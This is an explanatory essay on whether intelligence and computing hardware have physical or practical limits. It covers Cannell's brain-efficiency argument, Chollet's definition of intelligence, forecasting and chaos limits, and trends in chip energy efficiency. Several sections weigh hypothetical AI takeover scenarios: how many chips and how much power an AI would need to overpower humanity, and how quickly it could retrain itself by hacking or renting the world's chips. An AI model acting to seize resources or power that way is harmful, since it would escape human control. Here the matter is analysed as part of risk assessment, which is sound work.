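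In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel gave four winners $150 each, partly with Cannell's money. Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but the debate left him much more sceptical, and he now thought the tile model was probably invalid. Judging as a layman, he still found much of what Cannell wrote about design trade-offs sensible. This mixed verdict seems fair. The critics made a good case that the limit is not fundamental, but Byrnes, who knows the devices well, agrees that getting far below it would be very hard in practice.

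### Size and speed

Cannell accepts that the brain's radius is 10 to 100 times larger than strictly necessary. But a smaller brain would have less surface to lose heat from. He calculates that shrinking the brain tenfold at the same power would raise its temperature to about 900 °C if it could lose heat only by radiation.

Critics replied that heat is a much smaller problem for engineers than for animals. Byrnes imagined warehouses of brains grown in vats, each too large for a person to carry and cooled by liquid at 1 °C. They would be no more efficient than ours but could be much cleverer. Cannell objected that they would take years to train. He later said that the argument about size and temperature was not one of his core claims.

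Speed matters more to Cannell's case. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, roughly a million times slower than a chip's clock. He thinks the brain is slow because that saves energy. A circuit like the brain's would need 10 kilowatts to run at a million cycles a second and 10 megawatts at a billion. With a fixed amount of power, a larger memory has to run more slowly, and a learner needs a huge memory to store what it has learned. He estimates that a lifetime of experience compresses to about 10¹⁵ bits, roughly what the synapses can hold.

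Compared with the brain, graphics chips have little memory for the amount of arithmetic they can do. By Cannell's count, a 2021 chip could match a brain's arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of its memory, so holding one brain-sized network would take about 1,000 chips. Those chips could run 1,000 copies of the network at human speed, but not one copy a thousand times faster.

Yudkowsky had argued that speed gives machines a large advantage anyway, since a chip can do a billion operations in sequence each second and a neuron only about a hundred. Some problems take much less computation when solved in long chains of steps. Cannell answers that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them when it runs one instruction at a time. The brain also seems to need few steps, since people can understand a complicated scene in a tenth of a second to a second, which is time for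 between a dozen and a hundred steps. Which of them is right probably depends on the task. Cannell says there is a strong case that brains are inefficient at multiplying large numbers, and nobody knows how much of science is more like that than like vision.

He concludes only that no mind on conventional hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware. The artificial brain could still be much faster than a person. In 2023 he suspected that developers might soon be able to run a roughly human-level system at 100 or 1,000 times human speed, though at great expense.

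### How far the world's chips would go

Cannell argued mainly against the idea of a sudden jump, in which an AI improves itself from human level to the level of a whole civilisation within days. If neither hardware nor software can suddenly improve by several orders of magnitude, the AI has to get its extra computation from existing chips. In 2023 he estimated that the world had under a million high-end AI chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Together they could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day.

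He estimated that training a human-level system would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and assumed that each further level of ability would need a new training run ten times as large. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, the runs would take this long:

| Training needed for human level | One level up | Two levels up | Three levels up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |

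Cannell concludes that an AI with every chip in the world would gain almost one level in a week on the high estimate and perhaps three on the low one. Two is closer for the low estimate, because the third training run would be only about half finished. He also thinks it very unlikely that an AI could get all the chips. Only about a tenth were available to rent, and renting the whole stock would have cost more than $20 million a day. If chips scattered around the world couldn't train one model efficiently, the useful amount would fall by another factor of 10 to 100.

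Cannell's estimate of the stock of chips has gone out of date faster than the rest of his argument. The one-gigawatt site described earlier is seven times as fast as all the chips in that estimate together in eight-bit arithmetic, and still 1.6 times as fast in sixteen-bit. At the eight-bit rate, the 12-day runs in the table would take less than two days, with no need to hack or rent anything. But the next run would still take ten times as long, so a fixed stock of chips soon slows the process down. Cannell listed more available chips among the signs that would make a sudden jump more likely, along with low training costs, better methods of training across distant sites, and faster progress in chips, though he expected that progress to slow down.

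One commenter doubted that every improvement would need a new training run from scratch. AI researchers might mostly adjust and combine existing models, which takes much less computation. Cannell replied that large runs were still the only way for current models to gain much lasting knowledge. If that changes, his table would no longer give a limit on how fast AI could improve.

The table also assumes that software won't suddenly become much more efficient. Cannell argues that evolution went through an enormous number of brain designs over hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly converged on similar ones, and that AI researchers have since reached much the same designs with neural networks. If so, a design many orders of magnitude better would have to be very hard to find and unlike anything known. He doesn't accept AlphaZero as a counterexample, because it played far more games than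 any human professional and because Go is so simple that a small, fast network suits it better than a brain.

Cannell admits that this argument is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. One critic complained that it relied mainly on human vision, which is weak evidence about general reasoning. Another pointed out that computers also beat people at Dota 2, a video game much more complicated than Go. The same critic asked why the argument would not apply equally to animals. A chimpanzee's brain may also be efficient, yet humans, whose brains are similar but somewhat larger, went to the moon. Cannell answers that language let people pool what they knew and pass it on, and that such a change happens only once. It is hard to see why it could not happen again, since most of a person's skills are still lost when they die, and the perfect copying of software could be another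 change of the same kind.

A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* questioned Cannell's apparent assumption that hardware as efficient as the brain will come before rapid self-improvement. If the missing ingredient is an algorithm, as Byrnes believes, the world may already have more than enough hardware.

### A hundred terawatts

Cannell used an example to show what brain-like efficiency would mean for an AI takeover. Suppose the best software on graphics chips needs 10 chips and 10 kilowatts to match one human brain, and that overpowering humanity takes the equivalent of 10 billion brains. The AI would then need 100 billion chips and 100 terawatts. By Cannell's figure, the world produces less than 5 terawatts. If hardware could become a million times more efficient, as he takes Yudkowsky to believe, the same AI would need only about 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts, which is within the capacity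 of one large data centre.

The obvious thing to question is the 10 billion. One opponent called it too high by at least five orders of magnitude, and said that even 10 million simulated people would probably be enough. Many people spend their days driving or stacking shelves, and no number of them could replace an expert in chip design. A large part of what the experts do goes into coordinating with one another. The power needed falls in proportion:

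| Brain-equivalents needed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion (Cannell's example) | 100 billion | 100 terawatts |
| 10 million | 100 million | 100 gigawatts |
| 100,000 (five orders of magnitude fewer) | 1 million | 1 gigawatt |

The last row is within reach of a single very large site. The 10-kilowatt figure may also be too high, because at Carlsmith's central estimate each brain-equivalent on current chips would draw about 140 watts. At that rate, 10 billion of them would need only 1.4 terawatts.

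Cannell defended the figure as a rough measure of what humanity can do, including all its computers and AI systems. He also thought that inventing a completely new kind of computing hardware would take about as much intellectual work as people have already put into chipmaking. But he conceded that taking over the world would probably require less than 10 billion brains' worth of intelligence, and Byrnes pointed out that Hitler and Stalin had one brain each. The example is therefore a much stronger argument against an AI outgrowing the whole of civilisation overnight than against an AI outmanoeuvring it.

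### Pigeons and planes

Kokotajlo's comparison of planes with pigeons, which armies once used to carry messages, would matter even if all of Cannell's physics were correct. Kokotajlo guessed that planes still use more energy than pigeons to carry a kilogram a mile, and cost more to build per kilogram. A pigeon enthusiast in 1900 could have proved that no machine would ever be much more efficient than a bird, but the proof would not have helped them predict the next fifty years of warfare. Planes won because they could do things that birds could not, and because people were willing to pay for the fuel.

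AI developers can also pay for more power than the brain uses. Cannell estimated that a brain-scale agent running on 2021 chips would draw about a kilowatt, which would cost $2,000 a year with cooling, while renting the professional chips would cost about $20,000 a year. Electricity is a small part of the bill, so a laboratory can afford to waste a lot of it. Byrnes made the same point by comparing the cost of electricity with human wages. A machine that matched a person while using a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which at Cannell's price comes to less than $5 an hour.

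Cannell objected that energy can't be ignored, because an AI that used a billion times as much as a brain would be too expensive to train. Kokotajlo agreed, but replied that an AI that needed a billion kilograms of cheese every second would also fail, and nobody worries that cheese will limit AI. They eventually agreed on most of the numbers. Neither thought that using 100 or 1,000 times a brain's energy would stop AI. Cannell thought that 10,000 times would make it uneconomic, and that robots would need to be more efficient because they have to carry their own power.

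He also rejected the comparison with the pigeon enthusiast, because he had never denied that AI would outcompete people. He expected human-level AI or an early form of superintelligence by the end of the 2020s, and an unpredictable economic transformation by about 2048. He thought the world could run up to a trillion brain-scale agents once software and brain-like chips had cut the power per agent to 10 watts. When a critic took him to be claiming that humans are already near the cap, he denied it. He thought larger networks keep getting better at predicting the real world, with no limit in sight except the data, time and computation needed to train them.

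His case is therefore mainly about cost and speed. If he is right, the route through better chips has the least room for improvement, at least until someone builds a different kind of computer. Cheaper chips would still help, because a chip can be as energy-efficient as physics allows and still cost far more than necessary. A very large training run could also go well beyond one brain, but its owners would have to pay for nearly all of the extra computation instead of getting it free from better designs.

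One reader who accepted Cannell's model reasoned that power supplies would limit AI to about a billion brain-equivalents until it could build more generators. Rapid growth would therefore level off near the collective intelligence of humanity, with much better coordination. The reader had imagined something far beyond this and found the limit reassuringly low. Kokotajlo thought the description badly understated what such a system would be, and compared it to calling early humans elephants with better coordination. He expected people to lose control well before growth began to slow.

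## The case that more intelligence brings little beyond human level

Cannell sees limits in hardware, but other sceptics see them in the tasks themselves. They accept that machines may have far more computing power than a brain, but doubt that the extra thinking would achieve much, because people already do many things about as well as they can be done. Noughts and crosses is the extreme case, and the dispute is over how many important tasks resemble it. Judging by its title, Arle's "Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis" (2025) takes a similar view, since an asymptote is a level that a curve approaches but never passes.

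### Intelligence as a conversion rate

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural-network software Keras, separates intelligence from skill. A chess program may play brilliantly because its makers built in everything it needed, or because it practised on millions of games. To Chollet this shows only skill. Intelligence is how efficiently a learner turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. In simplified form, his definition is:

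intelligence = average over tasks of (value × skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the learner reaches. Generalisation difficulty measures how far a good solution differs from the simplest one that fits the practice examples. Priors are the relevant information the learner has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. If two learners start with no priors and reach the same level, the one that needs half the experience gets twice the score.

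A ratio like this can have a best possible value. Suppose a friend picks a number from 1 to 1,000 and answers only yes or no. Trying the numbers one at a time takes about 500 questions on average. Halving the remaining range each time takes at most ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and no strategy can guarantee success in fewer. Once someone knows to halve the range, more intelligence could help them choose each question faster, but it couldn't reduce the number of questions they need to be sure of the answer.

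The blogger Towell quotes a post by Chollet in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. In the post, Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, more polishing changes little. Towell takes him to mean that people are already close to the optimum. Machines would still have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but Chollet thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools such as notebooks and databases.

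The evidence that people are near the optimum is thin. Towell points to ARC, Chollet's set of visual puzzles for testing this kind of learning, on which people score about 85%. AI systems were far behind when Towell wrote, but they have since overtaken people on the original version. A puzzle score also measures only skill, while Chollet's formula divides skill by priors and experience. Nobody knows how much useful information evolution built into the human brain. The formula also depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no method can compute in general.

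Chollet was more cautious when he first set out the definition. He wrote that there was no reason to assume in advance that human efficiency is an upper limit, and that machines might generalise better than people or handle a wider range of tasks. He also listed tasks that people do badly. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule. They handle two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all.

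His definition also allows machines to surpass people without learning more efficiently. He treats the highest skill a system can reach as a separate quantity, which he calls its potential, and he leaves speed and energy out of the main formula. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could still read a million times as much and know far more. It would also keep the advantage of perfect copying. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, though he accepts it as one sign of intelligence.

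### What a notebook cannot do

Towell agrees that people learn from few examples nearly as well as possible, but he thinks tools make up for people's mental limits much less than Chollet supposes. A person can hold about seven things in mind at once. Someone who stores 500 variables in a notebook still has to think about them a few at a time, and may never see a pattern that depends on all 500. His example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule influence one another at once. Scientists with supercomputers worked on the problem for decades before AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, largely solved it.

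This goes a little too far. Whether an odd number of 500 switches are on depends on every switch, so looking at any seven can't settle it, but anyone with a pencil can work it out by going down the row. Tools help a great deal once somebody knows a procedure, but much less with noticing a pattern when there is no procedure for finding it. A larger working memory could matter most in that part of science.

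Towell also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which every problem-solving method does equally well on average across all possible problems. He concludes that human minds suit the problems our ancestors faced and must do badly at others. Chollet also uses the theorem to argue that every learner needs built-in assumptions, though he notes that the problems in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. Yudkowsky thinks the theorem is almost irrelevant to real machines and explains why in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.

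He compares several ways of predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular biased coin and poor for most others. A more general rule, due to Laplace, learns from the record:

chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of about 67%. Within a few hundred flips it does nearly as well as the first rule on the coin that suits that rule, and much better on other coins. But if the coin repeats heads, tails, tails for ever, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts almost every flip. Solomonoff induction, the ideal prediction method that AIXI uses, ranks above the person. It favours simpler explanations and would eventually find any pattern that a short program can produce, including many that no person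 would notice.

The theorem gives equal weight to worlds of pure noise, where nobody can learn anything, but in a world that contains patterns some learners are more general than others. This answers the claim that general intelligence is impossible. It also weakens Towell's argument, since the theorem can't show which real problems people are bad at. It doesn't establish how far above people a machine could get. Solomonoff induction, like AIXI, can't be run on any real computer, so some of the gap between it and a person may be impossible to close.

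### Forecasting and persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that few real tasks are like chess, where human limitations let machines do far better than people. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They still consider AI important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing.

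In forecasting, chance limits how much more intelligence can help. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance given everything that anyone could know. A perfect forecaster says 70% and averages 0.21. A less careful one says 80% and averages 0.22, while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If trained people already average 0.22, no machine can improve on them by more than 0.01.

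A difference that small can still be worth a lot of money. If a betting market also puts the chance at 80%, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen costs 20 cents. The perfect forecaster knows the ticket is worth 30 cents on average, an expected profit of 50%. The opportunity would shrink as more people bet, but anyone who looked only at the scores would have missed it.

Persuasion has a different kind of limit, because some people will refuse whatever anyone says. But a persuader rarely needs everybody. If a machine won over two more people in every hundred, ten million conversations would bring it 200,000 extra supporters. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the hardest cases, but *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early tests AI has already beaten people in debates and come close to the best forecasters.

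The reply also challenges the comparison with teams of people who use AI. If every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the human team, AI can hardly pull ahead, however capable it becomes. Chess shows how the person's contribution to such a team can shrink over time. David Levy, a chess master, won a 1968 bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Kasparov then argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the best computer alone, but according to the reply, the person no longer added anything by about 2013.

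Narayanan and Kapoor would say that chess was bound to be the exception. Protein folding is a better test of their view, because it matters outside a game and people had tried hard at it. The reply says the best human accuracy had stalled at about 40%, while AlphaFold reached about 90%. The 40% had looked like a limit on the task but turned out to be a limit on the methods people had found. One could fairly object that people built AlphaFold, so people with tools solved the problem. That defence works only as long as people still choose the problems and check the answers.

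They also argue that human power comes more from technology than from brains. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the related point that the most powerful people are not the cleverest. The reply is that powerful people hire clever ones, and that somebody had to think of the technology. Both answers seem right, but they show only that intelligence has been valuable so far, not that the next increase would be worth as much as earlier ones.

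### Chaos, missing facts and slow experiments

Some limits come from the world and apply to every mind. Weather is the standard example, because small errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose they double every two days:

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/2)

A forecast made with instruments ten times as precise starts with a tenth of the error. The error grows back to its old size after about 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 days, so a tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by only about a week.

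| Measurements more precise by a factor of | Extra days of forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 million | 40 |
| 10⁵⁵ | 365 |

The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Better thinking can improve the model or get more out of existing measurements, but it can't stop errors from doubling. A superintelligence won't know in March whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon in October. It could still know that October will be colder than July, and plan an event that would work in the rain.

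Missing facts are a simpler obstacle. If nobody recorded a coin flip and it left no trace, no amount of thought will recover the result. But people often have data that they can't yet use. AlphaFold learned from protein structures and sequences that scientists had already collected, so what had looked like a shortage of data was partly a lack of methods for using the data they had.

Experiments take time no matter how fast a scientist thinks. If a ten-year project involves two years of thinking and eight years of waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking would only shorten it to eight years. That assumes the experiments stay the same, but choosing better ones could shorten the wait too. In the guessing game, if each question took a week, guessing one by one would take nearly ten years on average, while halving the possibilities with each question would take ten weeks. An AI could gain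 that much only in fields where scientists are searching almost blindly, because in well-understood fields they already choose their experiments carefully. With enough laboratories, it could also run many experiments at once.

### Problems that are hard for everyone

Some problems, such as finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list, seem to need an enormous amount of computation. Suppose each extra city doubles the work. A computer a thousand times as fast can then handle only ten more cities in the same time, and one a million times as fast only twenty more. The arithmetic is the same as for the weather.

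This calculation is about the worst cases, and real problems are often much easier. Programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points, and a delivery company would be happy with a route 1% longer than the best. Nobody has proved that the worst cases must be so slow. Many computer scientists believe the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the work needed for certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations that AI systems have produced. If one of them turned out to be correct, some hard problems would be easier than most experts think, though solving them might still take too long in practice.

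Results of this kind set limits on problems, and it takes a further argument to derive a limit on minds from them. Chollet's definition of intelligence and Legg and Hutter's are both formal, so Pebblebed, an investment firm, goes too far when it argues in a blog post that computer science has no concept of intelligence from which anyone could calculate such a limit. But neither definition comes with a figure for how far above people a buildable machine could get.

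### Limited, and still far ahead

Genewein and colleagues agree that AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent. They see no guarantee that it could cure ageing, upload human brains or restore the climate. It could still be far better than people at most things, just as chess programs beat every human player without being able to examine every possible game. A limit on what any mind can do keeps AI's lead over people small only if people are already close to that limit. The case that they are is good in noughts and crosses, plausible in some kinds of forecasting and weak in mathematics.

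People may also be poor judges of how close they are to the limit. MIRI's reply gives the example of someone in 1517 who sees the design of an air conditioner. They could not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because it relies on a link between pressure and temperature that nobody then knew. They might have concluded that thick walls and shade were about as good as cooling could get. The example can't show that discoveries of that size remain to be made, but it is a reason to treat a feeling of being near the limit as weak evidence that the limit is near.

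Even a small lead can be decisive when a contest has many rounds. A player who wins each round 55% of the time, independently of the others, will win a best-of-101 match about 84% of the time and a best-of-1,001 match about 99.9% of the time. Real conflicts differ from this model because one disaster can end them early and the losing side can change its methods. Still, an AI would not have to be twice as good as its opponents at each step to beat them reliably.

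The limit may differ from task to task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against placing minds on a single scale. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same area. Such a system might design proteins far better than any laboratory but be no better than a good diplomat at changing a stubborn person's mind. It would not count as far above human level, but it might still be able to cause a catastrophe, depending on which tasks it was good at.

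## How much better chips can still become

If better thinking still improves results on important tasks, it will need computing power, and better chips have supplied that for longer than anything else. Operations per dollar limit how much computing a developer can buy, and operations per joule limit how much a power station can run. (One watt is one joule per second, so FLOP per joule and FLOP/s per watt are the same.) Both have grown for decades, but the causes of that growth have changed, and several can't be repeated.

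### Where the past gains came from

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors did most of the work. A chip computes by charging and discharging tiny switches and the wires between them, and each discharge turns a little energy into heat:

energy = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

Capacitance is the charge a part holds per volt, and smaller parts hold less. Engineers also lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistors, from 5 volts to roughly 1. The energy used per switch is proportional to the square of the voltage, so that change alone cut it by a factor of about 25.

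The voltage stopped falling because a transistor has to switch off as well as on. At room temperature, lowering the voltage on an ordinary transistor's control terminal by 60 millivolts cuts the current at most tenfold. If the operating voltage is too low, the current can't fall far enough, and billions of transistors leak when they should be off. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite two estimates of how low a working chip could go, 0.5 and 0.2 volts. (CMOS is the standard way of building digital circuits.) Reaching those voltages would cut the energy used per switch by a factor of about 2 or 12, and lowering the voltage could then save no more.

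Gains in computing's energy efficiency have slowed. From 1946 to 2000, operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years, a hundredfold gain per decade. Since 2000 they have doubled every 2.7 years, a 13-fold gain per decade.

Much of the later gain came from design. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications that can happen at the same time, so thousands of slower processors suit them better than one fast one. Chipmakers then added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Hennessy (2026) says in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that specialised designs won because they do more arithmetic per memory access and use less circuitry to control which operation comes next.

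Shorter numbers also helped. The circuit for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits, as the work does in long multiplication, so cutting numbers from 16 bits to 4 makes the circuit about 16 times smaller. AI models still work surprisingly well despite the rounding. According to Epoch AI, the raw number of operations per second on a graphics chip has risen only about 20% a year, and tensor cores and shorter numbers added further gains.

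Specialisation gives a mostly one-off gain, because the same general-purpose circuitry can only be removed once, but some of that gain is still available. Ho and colleagues calculate that NVIDIA's H100, its flagship of 2022, has about 148,000 transistors for every sixteen-bit operation it does in a clock cycle, while a bare multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve those operations, that third is still about ten times the minimum.

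Gains from using shorter numbers will run out sooner. Below four bits, only three, two and one remain, and each weight then holds so little information that a model needs more weights. Transistors can still shrink, but slowly. The industry's 2022 roadmap projects that the spacing between neighbouring gates, the parts that switch transistors on and off, will fall from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037.

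### What a dollar and a joule buy

Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips rose by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar hardly moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, still gives the 49% rate.

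Energy efficiency grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and its 2026 overview, *AI energy use*, both put the gain for leading chips at 40% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the gain for whole machines at 34% a year, nearly all of it from better chips. Epoch AI found slower growth in an earlier study covering 2010 to 2023.

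| Measure | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar, 2010–2023 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Operations per joule, 2010–2023 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Operations per joule, leading chips to 2024 | 40% | 2 years |
| Operations per joule, whole supercomputers to 2025 | 34% | 2.4 years |

The rows differ in method as well as period, so they are weak evidence that progress has sped up, but they do show that it hadn't stopped by the end of 2025. They also show how little of AI's growth comes from better chips. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch's count, and the cost of those runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. Dividing one by the other leaves a factor of about 1.4 a year for everything that increases the computing power a dollar buys.

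### Down the energy scale

In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt site, NVIDIA's Rubin chip does 7×10¹² eight-bit operations per joule, or about 1.4×10⁻¹³ joules per operation, including its share of the power for cooling and networking.

Ho and colleagues estimate how far conventional chips could go by adding up two costs, switching the transistors and charging the wires. A single switch could use as little as 3×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Multiplying two four-bit numbers takes somewhere between 30 and 3,000 switches, depending on how much control circuitry surrounds the multiplier. The wires follow a similar formula:

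energy in wires = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²

Each input has a wide range, so they drew values at random thousands of times and looked at the spread of results. The middle of it is 4.7×10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. That is the source of Epoch's 200-fold estimate, which compares it with the H100 after allowing for the different number formats. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so 40 times and 1,000 times are both quite plausible. (The range they print for the wires seems to leave the voltage unsquared. Correcting that might shift the middle estimate by a factor of two or so, well within their own uncertainty.)

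The Landauer limit is far lower. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and physics requires the lost information to leave as heat. The least heat per erased bit is

kT ln 2 = 1.38×10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3×10⁻²¹ joules

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is body temperature, 310 degrees above absolute zero. Cooling the chip doesn't get round this. At a tenth of the temperature each erasure costs a tenth as much, but even a perfect refrigerator then needs nine joules to pump out each joule of heat, so the total stays the same.

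An eight-bit multiplication on a conventional chip erases about ten bits, as Forethought assumed. Putting everything in eight-bit operations gives this scale:

| | Joules per operation | Orders of magnitude to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin data centre, 2026 | 1.4×10⁻¹³ | 2.2 |
| Estimated limit for conventional transistors | 9×10⁻¹⁶ | 4.5 |
| Landauer limit, ten erased bits | 3×10⁻²⁰ | 1 |
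| Landauer limit, one erased bit | 3×10⁻²¹ | no fixed gap |
| Reversible computing | no known minimum | |

Rubin is therefore about 170 times short of the conventional limit. Improving at 40% a year, chips would reach the limit in about 15 years, in the early 2040s. If the limit were five times nearer or further away, that date would move by about five years. Several orders of magnitude of improvement remain beyond the conventional limit, but today's kind of transistor can't reach them. It needs extra energy to switch reliably, one multiplication takes many switches, and charging the wires takes energy that Landauer's argument leaves out.

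A brain-equivalent at Carlsmith's central estimate draws 140 watts on Rubin. At the conventional limit it would draw less than 1 watt, compared with the brain's 20. At his high estimate it would draw about 85 watts at that limit, more than the brain does. So Cannell's claim that conventional hardware can hardly beat the brain depends heavily on how much arithmetic is needed to match the brain. It also depends on memory, which these figures mostly ignore.

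### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Ho and colleagues collected typical energy costs for modern chips. A picojoule (pJ) is 10⁻¹² joules.

| Step | Energy | Equivalent in sixteen-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| One sixteen-bit operation | 0.15 pJ | 1 |
| Moving a sixteen-bit number across the chip | 10 pJ | 64 |
| Fetching it from separate memory chips | 80 pJ | 530 |

Smaller transistors use less energy, but shrinking them does little to reduce the energy needed to send a bit a given distance along a wire. A centimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, so charging it to 0.7 volts takes half a picojoule for a single bit. That capacitance has barely changed in 15 years, because it depends much more on the wire's shape and the material around it than on the wire's size.

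A chip can keep its arithmetic units busy if it uses each number many times after fetching it from memory. Training does this by processing many examples together, but it is much harder to do when answering a single user. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing VC, explains that a model has to read all its active weights to produce each small piece of text. At small scale, it does only one or two operations per byte read, while Rubin could do about 900, so the arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time. Serving hundreds of users at once would use most of that idle capacity, but each user's conversation has its own stored data, which the chip can't reuse for other users.

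Memory has fallen further behind computing speed with each generation of chips. Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* summarises Epoch's study of 47 chips, which found that speed doubled every 2.3 years while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four. At those rates, speed grows 20-fold in ten years and the other two grow five- or six-fold. According to Wing VC, low-precision arithmetic speed rose at least 56-fold and memory bandwidth 11-fold between the A100, NVIDIA's flagship of 2020, and Rubin.

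Part of the cause is that ordinary memory stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and a circuit at the far end of a long wire has to detect that charge. A capacitor that shrinks too far holds too little charge to detect. Manufacturers have made capacitors taller and thinner to keep the charge up, but doing so gets harder with every step.

The 170-fold gain leaves out the energy of reading from separate memory, because Ho and colleagues wanted an optimistic bound and deliberately counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic units. If a brain-equivalent had to read 10¹⁴ bytes a second from separate memory, as Cannell argued, the reading alone would take 4 kilowatts at 5 picojoules per bit, and even perfect arithmetic wouldn't reduce that. To gain the full factor, designers would have to keep data close to where the chip uses it, or write software that needs less of it.

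### Dettmers and Fu

Tim Dettmers is a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods that run models using low-precision numbers. In December 2025, he argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that the gains from better chips were nearly over. He reasons that useful computation has to bring distant information together, and moving information takes more time and energy the further it travels. A chip's small, close memory is faster than its larger memory built with the same technology only because the larger one is further away. Designers could easily fit far more arithmetic units on a chip, but couldn't supply them with data fast enough.

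Dettmers thinks graphics chips reached their best performance for the money around 2018. After that, he says, chipmakers added features that each gave a one-time gain: sixteen-bit numbers, tensor cores, fast stacked memory, units for copying blocks of data, then eight-bit and four-bit numbers. Chipmakers have since adopted number formats like the ones he found in his own research on the best format. From here he expects trade-offs, such as saving memory but slowing arithmetic. Better ways of connecting chips in a rack might help until 2026 or 2027.

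In his view, steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. Exponentially better chips used to provide them, but once chips stop improving, spending has to grow exponentially instead. He therefore gave scaling one or two more years. He thinks a superintelligence would not change much, because it could not speed up the development and testing of new memory, and because today's main AI design is already close to the physical optimum.

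Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. The best training runs use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and systems answering users often use less than 10%. Training with four-bit numbers would bring further gains. Existing models were also trained on older hardware, so nobody had seen what clusters of 100,000 or more new chips could do. The two men debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed the overhead of moving data and Fu stressed the performance that software leaves unused.

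Newer chips give Dettmers some support. According to SemiAnalysis figures reported in gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), eight-bit operations per watt rose 47% from the H100's generation to Blackwell and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin, a factor of 2.7 in about four years, or 28% a year. The gain in sixteen-bit work is much smaller. The H100 does 1.4×10¹² operations per joule on its own, and the Rubin site does 1.6×10¹² with cooling and networking included. If the H100 had needed extra power in the same proportion as Blackwell Ultra, the gain would be about 50%. Eight-bit work ran twice as fast as sixteen-bit work on the H100 and runs more than four times as fast on Rubin, so NVIDIA has evidently devoted more of the chip to short numbers, which is the kind of trade-off Dettmers describes.

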